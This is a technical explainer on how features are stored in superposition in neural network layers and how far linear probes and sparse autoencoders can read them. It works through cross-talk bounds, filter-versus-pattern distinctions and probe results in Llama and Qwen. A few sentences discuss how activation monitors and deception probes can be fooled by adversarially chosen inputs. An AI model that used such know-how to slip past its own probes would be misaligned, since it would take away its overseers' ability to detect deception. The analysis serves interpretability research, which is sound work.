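Even without noise, a useful linear reader can't always avoid cross-talk. If we add a third feature to the plane, with writing direction a3 = (0, 1), a reader of feature 1 with no cross-talk would have to be perpendicular to both a2 and a3. Those two directions span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and its reading is always zero.

Each available reader therefore picks up some of feature 2, feature 3 or both. The direction a1 picks up 0.6 of feature 2 and none of feature 3, while b1 picks up −0.75 of feature 3 and none of feature 2. With t = 0.29, the reading contains 0.37 of feature 2 and −0.29 of feature 3.

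A reader can do a little better by also shrinking the signal. Suppose the three features are uncorrelated and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The smallest expected squared error for feature 1 then comes from the direction (0.82, −0.24), whose reading is 0.82 f1 + 0.30 f2 − 0.24 f3. Its error is 0.18² + 0.30² + 0.24² = 0.18. The same calculation for all three features gives:

| Feature | Error when reading along its writing direction | Best linear reader | Error of the best reader |
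|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.00 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | (−0.24, 0.68) | 0.32 |
| Total | 2.00 | | 1.00 |

Feature 2 has the largest error because it overlaps with both of the others. Reading it along its own writing direction gives an error of 1.00, which is no better than always guessing the average. Its best linear reader points in the same direction but is half as long.

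### The least error that linear readers can leave

The best readers' total error of 1.00 is the number of features minus the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the general result. If m features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the activation has no residual, the total squared error of any set of linear readers is at least

m − d

The proof uses the m-by-m table of products b_i · a_j, which can't be the identity matrix because its rank is at most d. The closest such table matches the identity in d perpendicular directions of feature space and is zero in the remaining m − d, each of which adds 1 to the error.

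The best readers reach this minimum whenever the writing directions span all d dimensions. As long as they do, rearranging them only moves error from one feature to another. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart also leave a total error of 1, but split it equally among the three features.

The arrangement does matter to someone who reads each feature along its own writing direction, scaled to length one. The error is then the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of directions, counting each pair twice. Shi and colleagues show that this sum is at least

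m(m − d) / d

To see why, put the overlaps in an m-by-m table with ones on the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least m²/d, with equality when all d are equal to m/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, so subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d. Dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives the lower limit on average squared overlap quoted earlier. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so some pair must overlap by at least √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))), the Welch bound.

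For three features in a plane, the minimum total is 1.5. The arrangement in the table has a total of 2.00, and the one with equal angles reaches the minimum. Mathematicians call an arrangement that reaches the minimum a tight frame. The squared overlaps of its vectors with any unit vector add up to m/d. For a tight frame, reading along the writing directions produces m/d times as much error as using the best linear readers, or 244 times as much for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

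That factor overstates how much a better reader can help. When the writing directions form a tight frame, the best reader for each feature is its own writing direction multiplied by d/m, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the writing direction and has the same AUROC. All of the improvement comes from shrinking the estimate towards the average, which doesn't help a detector whose threshold shrinks by the same factor.

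These bounds also apply to rare features if they are uncorrelated and equally common. With m features in d dimensions, linear readers can then explain at most d/m of a feature's variance on average. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the average R² can't exceed 0.41%.

Detection can still work when R² is this low. In the earlier example with about 100 of a million features active, the cross-talk on each reading was typically around 0.16. A threshold of 0.75 catches about 95 of the 100 active features and produces roughly one false alarm among all the others. The R² is tiny because each feature is active on only one input in 10,000, so its variance is only 0.0001, while the variance of the cross-talk is more than 200 times larger.

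The bounds also don't apply to nonlinear decoders, and they don't determine how much the cross-talk harms the model's own predictions. Correlations and unequal variances can reduce the error. If features 1 and 3 in the plane always have the same value, only two unknown numbers remain, and linear readers can recover all three features exactly. If the features have unequal variances, a layer can give the d most variable ones a dimension each, and the total error is then only the variance of the rest. The bounds are on the error averaged over inputs. Keeping the error small on every input with up to k active features is a different requirement, and the width it needs grows almost as fast as the square of k.

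### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between reading and writing directions before interpretability researchers did. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and want to interpret the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. A device that decodes a patient's intentions only needs to extract the signal accurately, but a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where it originates.

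In one of their examples, a classifier put more weight on a sensor that contained none of the signal than on the one that did. The reader b1 = (1, −0.75) is a milder case. The second coordinate contains nothing of feature 1, since a1 is (1, 0), but it measures feature 2, so b1 uses it to subtract feature 2's contribution. Its nonzero weight therefore doesn't mean that feature 1 is stored there.

A simple formula connects the two. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, the d-by-d table showing how each pair of coordinates varies together. The linear reader with the smallest squared error is Σ⁻¹ multiplied by the covariance between the activation and the feature. If the feature is uncorrelated with everything else in the activation, that covariance is simply a multiple of its writing direction a_i. The best reader b_i is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹a_i. Multiplying both sides by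 Σ gives

pattern = covariance × filter

up to scale. In the example with two features of variance 1 and no noise, Σ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) gives (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is a1. The filter and the pattern point the same way for every feature only if activations vary equally in all directions. Fel and colleagues apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, with the encoder as the filter and the decoder as the pattern.

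In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) checked patterns against a known writing direction by inserting concepts into the images given to classifiers. For instance, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of children's hands. They then measured the direction in which each concept moved a layer's activation.

The pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, were in all 13 convolutional layers of one type of network and on all three datasets. As expected, the classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

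Pahde and colleagues also proved that filters and patterns scale in opposite directions when a coordinate is rescaled. If one coordinate of every activation becomes ten times larger, the pattern's entry for it also becomes ten times larger, while its weight in a logistic probe without a penalty falls to a tenth. Rescaling the first coordinate of the example this way turns a1 into (10, 0) and b1 into (0.1, −0.75). The cosine between them drops from 0.8 to 0.13, although no reading has changed. A low cosine between a probe and a writing direction can therefore come from a few coordinates with unusually large values.

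### Features that occur together

For a feature that is either on or off, the pattern is the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues prove this for any data. But the difference of means is the writing direction only if the feature varies independently of everything else, and real features often don't.

Suppose feature 2 appears in a share q1 of the inputs that have feature 1 and a share q0 of those that don't. If nothing else differs between the two groups, the earlier formula for the difference of means becomes

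a1 + (q1 − q0) a2

A reader that uses this direction has a product of 1 + 0.6(q1 − q0) with a1 and 0.6 + (q1 − q0) with a2. The second number divided by the first is the cross-talk relative to the signal:

| q1 − q0 | Difference of means | Cross-talk relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1.48, 0.64) | 95% |
| 0.4 | (1.24, 0.32) | 81% |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 60% |
| −0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0% |

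The last row shows that an imbalance can help. If feature 2 is more common in examples without feature 1 than in examples with it, the difference of means tilts away from a2. Here the tilt is exactly right, because (0.64, −0.48) is b1 scaled down. Choosing data to get this result would require knowing the overlap between the two features in advance.

In a model with many features, small imbalances add up. Suppose 1,000 other features each occur five percentage points more often in one group than in the other, and their writing directions are perpendicular to each other and to a1. Together they add a component of length 0.05 × √1,000 = 1.58 to the difference of means, which is longer than a1. The cosine between the difference of means and a1 is then only 0.53.

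The usual remedy is to compare inputs that are identical except for the feature. Fel and colleagues did this with pictures of birds on land and water backgrounds. They estimated the background's direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that every type of bird was equally common in both groups. This is harder to do with text. For example, translating a passage into French also changes its length, punctuation and often its tone.

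Features that occur together affect a fitted probe less than a difference of means, but they can still cause cross-talk. In the example with two features and no noise, the reader (1, −0.75) recovers feature 1 exactly however often the features occur together, and a least-squares fit will find it unless they always do. With a noise variance of 1, however, the best linear reader's cross-talk from feature 2 is 37% of its signal from feature 1 when the features are uncorrelated, and 62% when their correlation is 0.5.

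The increase helps the reader fit the training data. When the features tend to occur together, the presence of feature 2 is evidence for feature 1, so a reader that removed the cross-talk completely would make larger errors on that data. The cross-talk becomes a problem when the correlation changes, as in a text about Christmas in July.

### Probe weights in Llama and Qwen

The gap between filters and patterns is large in language models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured it in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had each model reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. They then inserted the activation from each reasoning token into a second run whose prompt asked for only the answer. Some activations made the model answer correctly,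 and others did not.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to predict from an activation which of two outcomes would occur. On questions not used in training, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Across 150 probes (25 tasks, three layers and two models), they compared three directions: the probe's weights, the pattern computed from those weights and the covariance, and the difference between the two groups' average activations.

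| Directions compared | Median cosine in Llama 3.1 8B | Median cosine in Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For a least-squares probe without a penalty, the pattern and the difference of means are mathematically the same direction. These were logistic probes with a penalty on large weights, so the two directions could have differed somewhat. The 0.99 match mainly confirms that the probes behaved much like least-squares probes. It doesn't show that either direction is free of contamination.

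The lower cosines, 0.30 and 0.23, reflect a real property of the activations and correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so the weights and the pattern are clearly related. But using one in place of the other would mean using a very different direction.

The cosine also determines how sensitive the probe is to isotropic noise, which is spread evenly over all directions. If a writing direction has length one, a reader scaled to give the full signal has length 1 divided by the cosine between them, and it amplifies isotropic noise by that factor. For b1, this is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If we take the pattern as the writing direction, the probe amplifies the noise about 3.3 times at a cosine of 0.30 and about 4.3 times at 0.23. Such a probe can still be the more accurate reader, because the activations it is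 trained on vary much more in some directions than in others and it can avoid the noisy ones. But a small amount of isotropic noise would hurt it more than it would hurt the difference of means.

The weights were also less stable than the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for the weights in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the difference of means. An average is easier to estimate than a set of weights that must cancel many sources of variation.

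But an imbalance that runs through the whole dataset would affect every version equally, so stability doesn't show that the direction is clean. Token position is a plausible source of such an imbalance, because activations from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often than later ones. The difference of means should therefore include some of whatever encodes position. Control probes that could use only the success rate at each position had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the real probes' accuracy, but it could still account for part of the difference of means.

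### From the probe to the difference of means

A probe and a difference of means are two points on one continuous scale. Every direction has an R², which measures how well the projection onto it predicts the feature, and a variance, which measures how much the activations vary along it. Fel and colleagues show that the least-squares probe maximises R² alone, while the difference of means maximises R² times the variance. In the two-feature example without noise, a1 has an R² of 0.74 and a variance of 1.36, for a product of 1.00. The direction b1, scaled to length one, has an R² of 1 and a variance of 0.64, for a product of 0.64.

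Continuum regression, a statistical method from 1990, turns this into a family of directions by maximising

R² × variance^γ

At γ = 0 the result is the least-squares probe, and at γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows past 1, the result turns towards the direction with the most variance, whether or not that direction is related to the feature.

Fel and colleagues tested the family on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds. In their training pictures, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the background. They trained classifiers on activations from the frozen image model DINOv2 and penalised any dependence on the background along a chosen direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

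Penalising the direction at γ = 0 gave only about 61% accuracy with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, where the difference of means lies, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier improved by about another 1.5 percentage points, but the linear one did not improve further.

The two-feature example shows why the probe's direction did badly. A classifier with weights (0.75, 1) is perpendicular to b1, so a penalty along b1 doesn't affect it. But its dot product with a1 is 0.75, so it still depends heavily on feature 1. A penalty can stop a classifier from using a feature only if it acts along the direction in which the feature moves the activation.

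The experiment measured bird classification after a penalty, in one image model. It didn't measure how well each direction detected the background, so it doesn't show that the difference of means is a better detector. It also doesn't show whether the same direction is the right one for steering a language model.

### Reading and writing directions at right angles

Linear reading can be accurate even with lower cosines between reading and writing directions than those in Llama and Qwen. Garg and colleagues prove (Proposition 9) that linear readers can recover every feature to any fixed accuracy even when each feature's reading direction is almost perpendicular to its writing direction. At the same time, all the writing directions can point almost the same way, and so can all the reading directions.

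Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one: c_i for each feature, plus two extra vectors, a* and b*. It then sets

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

Every active feature moves the activation along the shared direction a*, to which the readers barely respond. With λ = 3, two features fit into four dimensions like this:

- a1 = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a2 = (0, 1, 3, 0)
- b1 = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b2 = (0, 1, 0, 3)

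The product b1 · a1 is 1 and b1 · a2 is 0, so the readings are perfect, with no cross-talk. But the cosine between a1 and b1 is only 0.1. The cosine between a1 and a2 is 0.9, so someone who compared only the writing directions would wrongly expect severe cross-talk.

The readers in this arrangement have a length of √10, or about 3.2, so they amplify isotropic noise by that factor. With more features than dimensions, the c_i can't all be exactly perpendicular, and the long shared components magnify the small overlaps that remain. The width that Garg and colleagues' proof requires grows with the fourth power of 1 + λ, which is 256 for λ = 3, but only with the logarithm of the number of features.

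Proposition 11 shows what rules such arrangements out. If no reading or writing direction is longer than γ (here a length, unrelated to the exponent above) and every reading is within ε of the truth, the cosine between a feature's own two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². This follows almost immediately from the definition of a cosine, since b_i · a_i must be at least 1 − ε and the product of the two lengths is at most γ². The lengths also limit how closely two different features' writing directions can align. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

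| Maximum length | Cosine between a feature's own two directions | Cosine between two features' writing directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.99 | at most 0.15 |
| 1.1 | at least 0.82 | at most 0.59 |
| 1.25 | at least 0.63 | at most 0.79 |
| 3.16 | at least 0.10 | no useful limit |

The familiar picture, in which each feature has a single direction and different features are nearly perpendicular, therefore holds only if the lengths are very close to 1. A 10% increase allows two writing directions to be only 54 degrees apart.

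These lengths are hard to measure in a trained model because the scale of a feature is arbitrary. Doubling a_i and halving b_i leaves every reading of feature i unchanged. For a feature's own two directions, only the product of the lengths matters. This product is 1.25 in the opening example and 10 in the four-dimensional one. For the median probe in Llama, the product is about 3.3 if the pattern is the true writing direction.

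## How many features one layer can keep readable

No arrangement of reading and writing directions works unless the layer is wide enough for it. The width it needs depends on whether the reader is linear, and on whether the readings must be right for every combination of active features or only for most of them. Mathematicians have separate results for these cases:

| Result | Reader | Inputs covered | Width |
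|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Nonlinear, solves a new problem for each activation | Every combination of up to k active features, recovered exactly | Order k log(m/k) is enough |
| Garg and colleagues | One fixed linear reader per feature | Every combination of up to k active features with values from −1 to 1, with error below ε | Order k² log m is enough, and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
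| Vompa | Each feature's own writing direction | One combination at a time, with random directions, error below ε and a small chance of failure | Order k log m is enough |

"Order" here means up to a factor that doesn't depend on k or m, though that factor matters a great deal for a layer of realistic size.

Garg and colleagues' linear guarantee requires one fixed set of directions to give accurate readings for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features active out of a million, there are about 10^442 combinations. Vompa's linear result applies to a single combination, picked without looking at the directions, which are then drawn at random. The readings of all m features are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any combination picked this way, but a given set of directions may still fail on some combinations.

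A trained model uses one set of directions for many inputs, so the result applies only on average. If δ is 1%, random directions fail on 1% of feature combinations on average, and there is at most a 10% chance of drawing directions that fail on more than 10% of them. That may be good enough for ordinary text, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for inputs on which a monitor fails.

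### What a nonlinear reader can do

Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed compressed sensing in the 2000s to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Its standard method, basis pursuit, finds the set of feature values that produces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Suppose the three earlier features in a plane, with writing directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), produce the activation (0.6, 0.8). This could come from feature 2 alone at a value of 1, or from feature 1 at 0.6 and feature 3 at 0.8, for a total of 1.4. Basis pursuit returns feature 2 alone because its total is smaller. It recovers any single active feature in this plane exactly, which no set of linear readers can do with three features in two dimensions. But if features 1 and 3 were active at 0.6 and 0.8, it would still return feature 2, incorrectly.

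For larger k, the directions have to meet a stronger condition. Different combinations of k features must give different activations, and the difference between two such combinations involves at most 2k features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that the usual condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the squared length of every weighted sum of up to 2k writing directions to stay close to the sum of the squared weights. Such a sum can then be zero only if all its weights are zero, so no two combinations give the same activation. Random directions very probably have this property once d is of order k log(m/k). If the property holds strongly enough, a little noise in the activation causes only a proportionally small error.

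k log(m/k) is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k of m features are active. Choosing 100 out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, so 4,096 dimensions could record the choice even at one bit each. But reading the choice this way requires knowing all the writing directions and solving a new problem for every activation.

### Why order k² log m is enough for linear readers

Garg and colleagues' construction reads each feature along the same direction used to write it. All directions have length one, and no two overlap by more than ε/k. When k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, each one adds at most ε/k of cross-talk to the reading of any other feature, so the total cross-talk on a reading is at most k × ε/k = ε.

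Such directions are easy to generate. Garg and colleagues set each of the d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The overlap between two directions is then an average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that it exceeds μ in size to 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to δ, with μ = ε/k, gives

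d = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The k² arises because doubling k halves the allowed overlap, and halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k it can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

### Why no arrangement needs much less

The construction allows for the worst case, in which k overlaps all have the largest allowed size and the same sign. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can improve much on this worst case, even with separate reading directions.

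Suppose a set of readers meets the guarantee. With only feature i active, its reading must be within ε of 1. With feature i absent and any k others active, the cross-talk on its reading must stay below ε. To rule out a width, it is therefore enough to find one reader b_i and 2k other features whose products b_i · a_j are all larger than ε/k in size. At least k of these products have the same sign. If those k features are active together, their cross-talk exceeds ε. The proof finds them in four steps:

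1. **Some product must be large.** The table of products b_i · a_j has rank at most d. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves that an n-by-n table with ones on the diagonal and entries no larger than μ elsewhere has rank at least a constant times ln n / (μ² ln(1/μ)), for μ between 1/√n and 1/2. If d is smaller than that, at least one entry off the diagonal must be larger than μ.
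2. **Every large group contains such a pair.** Any r features have their own smaller table, whose rank is also at most d. If d is too small, every group of r features therefore includes two that interfere. Garg and colleagues use r = m/(4k + 1), which is about 2,500 for a million features and k = 100.
3. **So there must be many pairs.** Draw a dot for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines for which every r dots include a linked pair. The most economical drawing divides the dots into r − 1 equal groups and links all the dots within each group. Here the groups have about 401 members, so a feature interferes with about 400 others, or 4k.
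4. **Some reader picks up at least 2k features.** A line means that at least one of the two features affects the other's reading, but not necessarily both. The average reader therefore picks up at least 200 features, or 2k, and some reader must have at least the average. At least 100 of its products have the same sign.

Alon's bound starts from the same eigenvalue argument that gave the lower limit on average overlap. For a symmetric table, this argument shows that the rank is at least n/(1 + (n − 1)μ²). When μ is below 1, that value never exceeds 1/μ², however many features there are. To get a bound that keeps growing with the number of features, Alon raises every entry of the table to a power. The ones stay the same, the small entries become much smaller, and the rank grows by a limited amount. Applying the eigenvalue argument to the new table gives a stronger bound on the rank of the old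 one. The remaining factor of ln(1/μ) is why Garg and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k.

Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, had already sketched how to use Turán's theorem to count large entries. Malykhin also proved by another method that if d is only a constant multiple of log m, and every entry is within 1/3 of its ideal value, then a fixed share of all the entries must have size at least a constant divided by √d. Cross-talk in a layer that narrow therefore can't be limited to a few pairs of features, however the features are arranged.

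Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies only when m is greater than 5k³/ε². With a million features and an error of 0.5, that covers k up to 36. They don't consider this a serious restriction because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, and the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. But the target for Gemma Scope 2 was 10 to 150 active latents per token. At k = 100 and the same error, the bound would apply only with more than 20 million features.

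### Thresholds, biases and activation functions

Many linear readouts only need to detect whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove that this doesn't reduce the order of the required width. If each of the m features is either on or off, and each readout has its own threshold and must be correct on every input with up to k active features, the layer still needs order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

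Adding a constant and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't help either. Suppose the output is positive exactly when the feature is present. An increasing function never reverses the order of two numbers, so every input with the feature must already have a higher inner product than every input without it, and a threshold on the inner product alone would work too. The bound therefore covers the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders of sparse autoencoders. Vompa also counts TopK encoders as linear readers, but the proof doesn't cover them directly because their cut-off varies with the input.

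This is consistent with the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The threshold there did far better than a linear estimate, but it still failed when both features were active, and the width theorem allows no failures.

A direct count gives a specific number for k = 100 and a million features. Suppose every feature has a threshold that is always right, and scale each reader so that b_i · a_i = 1. The reading is 0 when nothing is active and 1 when only feature i is, so the threshold is at least 0 and less than 1. Any 100 other features must then add less than 1 to the reading in total, to avoid a false alarm when feature i is inactive, and any 99 others must subtract less than 1 in total, to avoid a miss when it is active.

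So at most 199 of the reader's products with other features can be large, and the squares of those add up to less than 2. All the rest are smaller than 1/99 in size. Together with the 1 on the diagonal, the squares in the reader's row of the table come to less than

3 + 1,000,000/99² ≈ 105

But in any table of rank d with ones on the diagonal, the squared entries add up to at least m²/d, or m/d per row on average. So m/d must be less than 105, and d must be more than 9,500.

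A layer with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't keep a million features readable on every input where 100 of them are active, however their directions are arranged. The same count rules out any k above 65, but it doesn't settle whether a k of 65 or less is possible.

### One combination at a time

Vompa's result needs far fewer dimensions because cross-talk from random directions mostly cancels. With k features active in d dimensions, the cross-talk is typically about √(k/d). If all k overlaps had the same sign, it would be about k/√d.

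Vompa shows that the cross-talk on one reading reaches ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). Allowing for all m readings gives a sufficient width of

d = (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

This assumes that the activation contains only the features. Vompa's full formula reserves part of the allowed error for noise, and reserving half makes the required width four times larger.

The k² also follows from the formula. To cover every combination with the same directions, we can divide the allowed failure probability δ by the number of combinations. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(m/k), and the formula multiplies it by 2k/ε², which again gives a result of order k² log(m/k).

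### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

These results are easier to compare in one layer. Let it have 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and store a million features along random directions of length one. Every active feature has the value 1, there is no residual, and each feature is read along its own writing direction. The cross-talk on a reading then has a standard deviation of √(k/d), or √k/64. Treating it as normally distributed gives:

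| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of cross-talk | AUROC of one reader | False alarms across all features, threshold 0.5 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | practically 1 | practically none | practically 100% |
| 50 | 0.110 | practically 1 | 3 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.999997 | 687 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.221 | 0.9993 | 11,800 | 1.6% |

When 100 of 1,000,000 features are active, a feature's reader almost always scores an input with the feature above one without it. But an absent feature reads above 0.5 about 0.07% of the time. Across the 999,900 absent features, that gives 687 false positives, compared with 100 features that are present.

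The same thing happens with a single probe. If its feature is present on 100 tokens out of a million, and 100 features are active on each token, the probe will give about 687 false alarms and 100 true ones. A near-perfect AUROC doesn't reveal this, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the feature is.

A higher threshold helps, as the earlier calculation with 0.75 showed. But at k = 100, no threshold classifies all million features correctly on most inputs, because the highest reading among absent features is typically about 0.76 and the lowest among active features is typically about 0.61. At k = 50, a threshold of 0.65 classifies every feature correctly on about 96% of inputs.

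R² is about 0.4% in every row of the table, close to the limit of d/m that applies to linear readers on average. A feature's variance is about k/m and the variance of the cross-talk is about k/d, so their ratio is d/m whatever k is. R² is therefore the same with 20 active features, when detection is almost perfect, as with 200, when nearly all the alarms are false. Cross-talk lowers R² even when it is too small to push a reading across the threshold.

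In the worst case for a typical reader, the 100 active features are the ones that overlap with it most in the positive direction. Each adds about 0.06 to the reading, for a total of about 6.2, roughly 40 standard deviations above what random features would give. Seven or eight well-chosen features are enough to push an absent feature's reading to 0.5. So even at k = 20, where random combinations cause practically no errors, the layer can't guarantee correct readings for every combination.

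### What the constants do to the published figures

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give two numbers for a million features with 100 active. They report that nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and point out that a typical width of 4,096 is well above the first and far below the second. These numbers are k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), with the unknown constants set to 1 and the allowed error left out. With an error of 0.5 and, where directions are random, a failure probability of 0.01, the explicit formulas give:

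| Calculation for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Dimensions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| k ln(m/k) | 920 | Scaling only |
| (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 20,000 | Scaling only |
| Direct count above | 9,500 | Necessary for thresholds that are always right |
| Vompa's formula | 15,300 | Enough for one combination at a time |
| Vompa's formula extended to all combinations | 830,000 | Enough for every combination of on-or-off features |
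| Garg and colleagues' formula | 2.6 million | Enough for every combination, but more than m |

The last figure is useless in practice, because 2.6 million dimensions are enough to give each of the million features its own dimension, with no cross-talk. Garg and colleagues' construction saves space when there are enough features, since its width grows only with log m, but a million isn't enough at k = 100.

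Extending Vompa's formula to all combinations lowers the figure to 830,000 dimensions, only 17% fewer than one dimension per feature. With random directions, the worst-case cross-talk is 6.2 at 4,096 dimensions and shrinks with the square root of the width, so reducing it to 0.5 even for a typical reader takes more than 600,000 dimensions. A carefully designed arrangement might need far fewer, but it would still need more than 9,500.

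Vompa's figure of 15,300 is fairly tight, since the normal approximation used for the table of false alarms gives a width of about 13,100 for the same guarantee. His formula guarantees that 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features at a time, while Garg and colleagues' formula guarantees only 3.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion about linear readers therefore holds for this example if the readings must be right on every input, although the figure of 20,000 doesn't prove it. Their conclusion about nonlinear readers depends on the missing constant. If that constant were above about 4.5, nonlinear recovery would also need more than 4,096 dimensions.

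### Directions in a trained model

Spreading feature directions more evenly than random would barely reduce their overlap, although the directions a model learns aren't random. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical random overlap is only about 0.2% above the smallest any arrangement can achieve. Training can do noticeably better than random only by changing which features overlap.

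Malykhin notes that some low-rank matrices stay close to the identity even though only a share of about log m / d of their entries are nonzero, up to a constant. Most pairs of features then don't interfere at all, but the rest interfere more strongly. If the features in those remaining pairs never occurred together, a threshold could filter out the cross-talk. Shi and colleagues describe this in toy models, where features that rarely occur together can share a line in opposite directions with little downside.

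Training can also make features that occur together overlap, as with "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Their cross-talk can then add up instead of cancelling. Suppose an English passage about Paris activates ten features connected with France, and each overlaps by 0.05 with the reading direction for "is in French". These ten alone add 0.5 to the "is in French" reading. With 100 active features, an average overlap of only 0.005, a third of the typical random overlap, also adds 0.5.

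Vompa's guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because it requires the active features to be chosen independently of the directions. Garg and colleagues' guarantee covers them but requires a width that real layers don't have. Vompa calls the link between his results and language models speculative, and says it is unknown how much the models rely on linear accessibility.

Real features also vary in strength. In Vompa's calculation, each active feature adds its squared value to the variance of the cross-talk, so one feature with the value 10 adds as much variance as 100 features with the value 1. Weak features are harder to detect. If the weakest active feature has the value 0.1 and the strongest has the value 1, a threshold is certain to separate present from absent features only if the error stays below 0.05. At k = 100, Vompa's formula then requires about 1.5 million dimensions, again more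 than one per feature.

A layer may not use its dimensions equally, either. If the features' directions were spread over only half of the 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features would cause as much cross-talk as 200 do in the full space, and the number of false alarms would rise from 687 to about 11,800.

A layer can still give a clean reading of one particular feature. It can reserve a dimension for an important feature and store all the others in the remaining 4,095, which hardly increases their cross-talk. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored their most important features at right angles. The lower bounds limit how many features can be readable at once, so a company can't use them to determine whether its deception probe gives a clean reading.

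Nobody knows m or k for a real model. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) addresses m by estimating how many nearly perpendicular directions a model's space can support. It uses the embedding matrix, which holds the model's token vectors, as a measurable stand-in for the whole space. This count limits how many features could fit at a chosen overlap, but it doesn't give the number the model has learned. Shi and colleagues also point out that keeping pairs of directions apart doesn't by itself guarantee that sums of them can be read.

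The number of active features, k, matters more than the total number of features. In the example, doubling the total doubles the false alarms, while doubling k from 50 to 100 multiplies them by more than 200. At a threshold of 0.5, the range of 10 to 150 active latents in Gemma Scope 2 corresponds to anywhere from practically no false alarms to several thousand per token.

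## Experiments in which the true features are known

Researchers can't count the features of a trained language model, but they can generate artificial activations from features they have chosen. They pick a writing direction for each feature, draw the feature values at random, and add up the directions multiplied by their values. They then score every reading against the true value. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate an autoencoder's true quality only on synthetic data of this kind.

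Researchers can also use synthetic data to find out why a reading is wrong. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, split the problem into two tasks. Dictionary learning finds the dictionary of writing directions. Sparse inference uses a given dictionary to work out which features are active on one input. A sparse autoencoder learns to do both at once, so its bad readings could come from wrong directions or from an encoder that makes poor use of good ones. Researchers disagree about which cause matters more, and David Klindt has co-authored papers emphasising each.

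### Familiar features in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations that obey the linear representation hypothesis exactly. In one typical setting, 100 features with random writing directions share 47 dimensions. Ten features are active at a time, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether feature 1's value is above 0.5.

Whenever feature 1 is active in the training data, the nine other active features come from the first half of the list. In the test data, they come from the second half. Training therefore covers every feature but never combines feature 1 with features from the second half, just as a set of texts might mention Christmas and July but never Christmas in July.

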